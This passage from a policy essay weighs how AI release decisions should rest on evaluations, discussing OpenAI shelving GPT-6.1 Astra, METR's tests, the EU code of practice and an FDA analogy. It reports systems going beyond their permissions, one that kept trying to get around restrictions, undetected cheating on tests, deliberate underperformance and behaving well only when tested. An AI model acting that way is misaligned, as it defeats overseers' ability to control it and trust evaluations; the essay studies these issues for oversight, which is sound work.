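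The precaution had already limited how OpenAI's staff could use the system before the September classification. Limiting internal use is sensible if the harm could begin inside the company, but it also kept researchers from work that might have been harmless. The Critical label does not show whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI based its decision about the next version on the model's behaviour, not on a capability threshold. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the system did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its permitted target, but that result applied to an earlier version and a particular kind of task.

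The reported reason is a conclusion with no failure rate attached. To judge the decision, an outsider would want to know what the tests asked the system to do, how often it went too far, how serious those cases were and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. A system that opens one unneeded file in 20 tasks and a system that attacks another company once in 1,000 tasks could both be called "not reliable".

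The decision shows that a developer can withhold a system because of internal tests, even at some commercial cost. To tell whether OpenAI applies a consistent standard, people would also need to see the limit it set before the tests and how it treated other systems that came close to that limit.

OpenAI did not necessarily need a precise failure rate to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because one confirmed, serious failure can be enough to delay a release. It would need much better evidence to release a later version. Palia and colleagues write that such a decision may require, among other things, tests of actual outcomes, assumptions about how people will use the system, and plans for monitoring.

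### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a standard for the tests themselves. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced systems, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is correct within the test and is not caused by a fault in the method. External validity means that the result is a usable proxy for the system's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that others can repeat the test and get the same result. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, undetected cheating would threaten internal validity, and a system that behaved well only during tests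 would threaten external validity.

The code also deals with tests that underestimate a system. Signatories must draw out the system's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and reduce the risk that it deliberately performs badly. These requirements suit a claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability. They would be less useful for estimating how often the system will fail for ordinary users, since an attacker's requests are not typical.

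To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories to the code define measurable risk levels and add a safety margin. The margin has to account for uncertainty about the system, the evaluation and the safeguards. The code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to consider. A developer whose earlier forecasts were often too low by half should therefore leave a larger margin than one whose forecasts were nearly always right.

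This is close to a tolerance, but the code does not specify its size. Suppose the limit is 10 failures per 100,000 uses and the forecast is 4. A developer who thinks a twofold margin is enough will accept the system, and one who wants a fivefold margin will not. Both can claim to have followed the code unless a regulator challenges the margin.

### Which frameworks give numbers

| Framework | What the stakes affect | Tolerance in numbers | Required confidence in numbers |
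|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft of 2025 | Acceptance criteria and amount of evidence | No | No, though companies should report confidence intervals |
| OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework | Safeguards before release or during development | No, though it puts figures on severe harm | No |
| EU code of practice | Risk levels, safety margin and evaluations | No | No |
| Palia and colleagues' proposal | Depth of reporting and evidence for each decision | No, the decision-maker must state the rule | No |

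OpenAI's figures for deaths and economic damage describe the size of the harm the company wants to prevent. They don't set a limit on how likely that harm can be or how inaccurate a test can be. Two companies could agree that thousands of deaths would be severe and still disagree about whether a 0.1% chance of causing them was acceptable.

Palia and colleagues make a good case that no single passing score could cover decisions as different as repairing a product, choosing between two versions and releasing one to the public. They also warn against inventing a threshold when nobody can defend one. An exact limit can give false confidence if the test never measured the harm.

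But this is a reason to set different numbers for different decisions rather than leave them out. The company with Drug A could propose to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.1% of participants sent home would have an untreated reaction. The FDA could reject either figure, but both sides would know what they disagreed about. If they only agree that the evidence should be "commensurate with the risk", they may find out after the test that they meant different things.

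Palia and colleagues propose a record that would require part of this. For each decision, a company would write down the exact version of the product, the claim it needs to establish, what the evidence leaves uncertain, who accepts that uncertainty and what would trigger a new review. An independent reviewer, or one from another department, would then challenge the argument.

The record is related to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Both are easier to inspect than a single score, but neither improves a bad test. Palia and colleagues acknowledge that companies could fill in the record without thinking seriously. Their proposal also has little evidence so far. It draws on the experience of three Microsoft employees and twelve illustrative product types, and they did not test whether the record leads to better decisions.

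### Who should decide

Developers have a strong case for running the tests themselves. They know how they trained a system, can examine its internal calculations, and can repeat a test within hours of finding a problem. They may also notice failures that an outside body with a fixed list of tests could easily miss, as OpenAI's staff did with the system that kept trying to get around restrictions.

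The case for letting developers set the standard is weaker. They earn money from a release, while many of the people who would suffer from a serious failure never agreed to the risk. Developers also face pressure from competitors. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That could make sense if holding back would no longer prevent the harm, but it also lets the least careful competitor affect the standard.

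Outside evaluators don't share the developer's interest in a release, but they depend on the developer for access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed information from OpenAI that the company had a right to keep out of METR's published conclusions. Evaluators may also be reluctant to annoy a developer whose next system they hope to test. Formal independence is of limited use to an evaluator who cannot see the system's reasoning or choose the tests.

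Regulators can demand access if the law lets them, and they have a better claim to decide which risks the public should take. But they can be biased too. People are more likely to blame them for a visible disaster than for keeping a safe, beneficial product off the market, so regulators may underestimate the harm of wrongly rejecting a system. They can also be understaffed or slow. The FDA had still not finalized its draft almost two years after publishing it, while AI developers release new systems every few months.

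The FDA's procedure suggests a way to divide the work between company and regulator. The company proposes the context of use, the model risk and the plan, and the agency can object before testing starts. The company then uses its knowledge to run the tests. It has to report departures from the plan, so it cannot quietly choose an easier purpose after seeing the results. The agency then makes its own judgement.

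The comparison has limits. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, while the EU code asks companies for a report on safety and security before release but doesn't make them wait for approval. Most drugs also have a fairly specific use, whereas nobody can list every context of use for a general-purpose AI system. An agency that had to examine every possible use would either delay releases for years or approve them without understanding most of what it approved.

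Regulators could set limits for the few failures that could do the most harm without examining every use. For example, an outside body could set the highest acceptable risk that a system helps a novice make a weapon, and how confident a developer must be before claiming its system is below that limit. The developer could propose and run the tests, and independent evaluators with access to the system and its records could check some of them. For less serious uses, such as sorting a company's letters, the customer usually knows better than a regulator how much harm a mistake would do.

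An outside limit would leave hard disagreements about the numbers, and a regulator with little technical knowledge might choose bad ones. But a developer already implicitly chooses them whenever it releases a system. An outside limit would at least let other people see the choice and object before the release.
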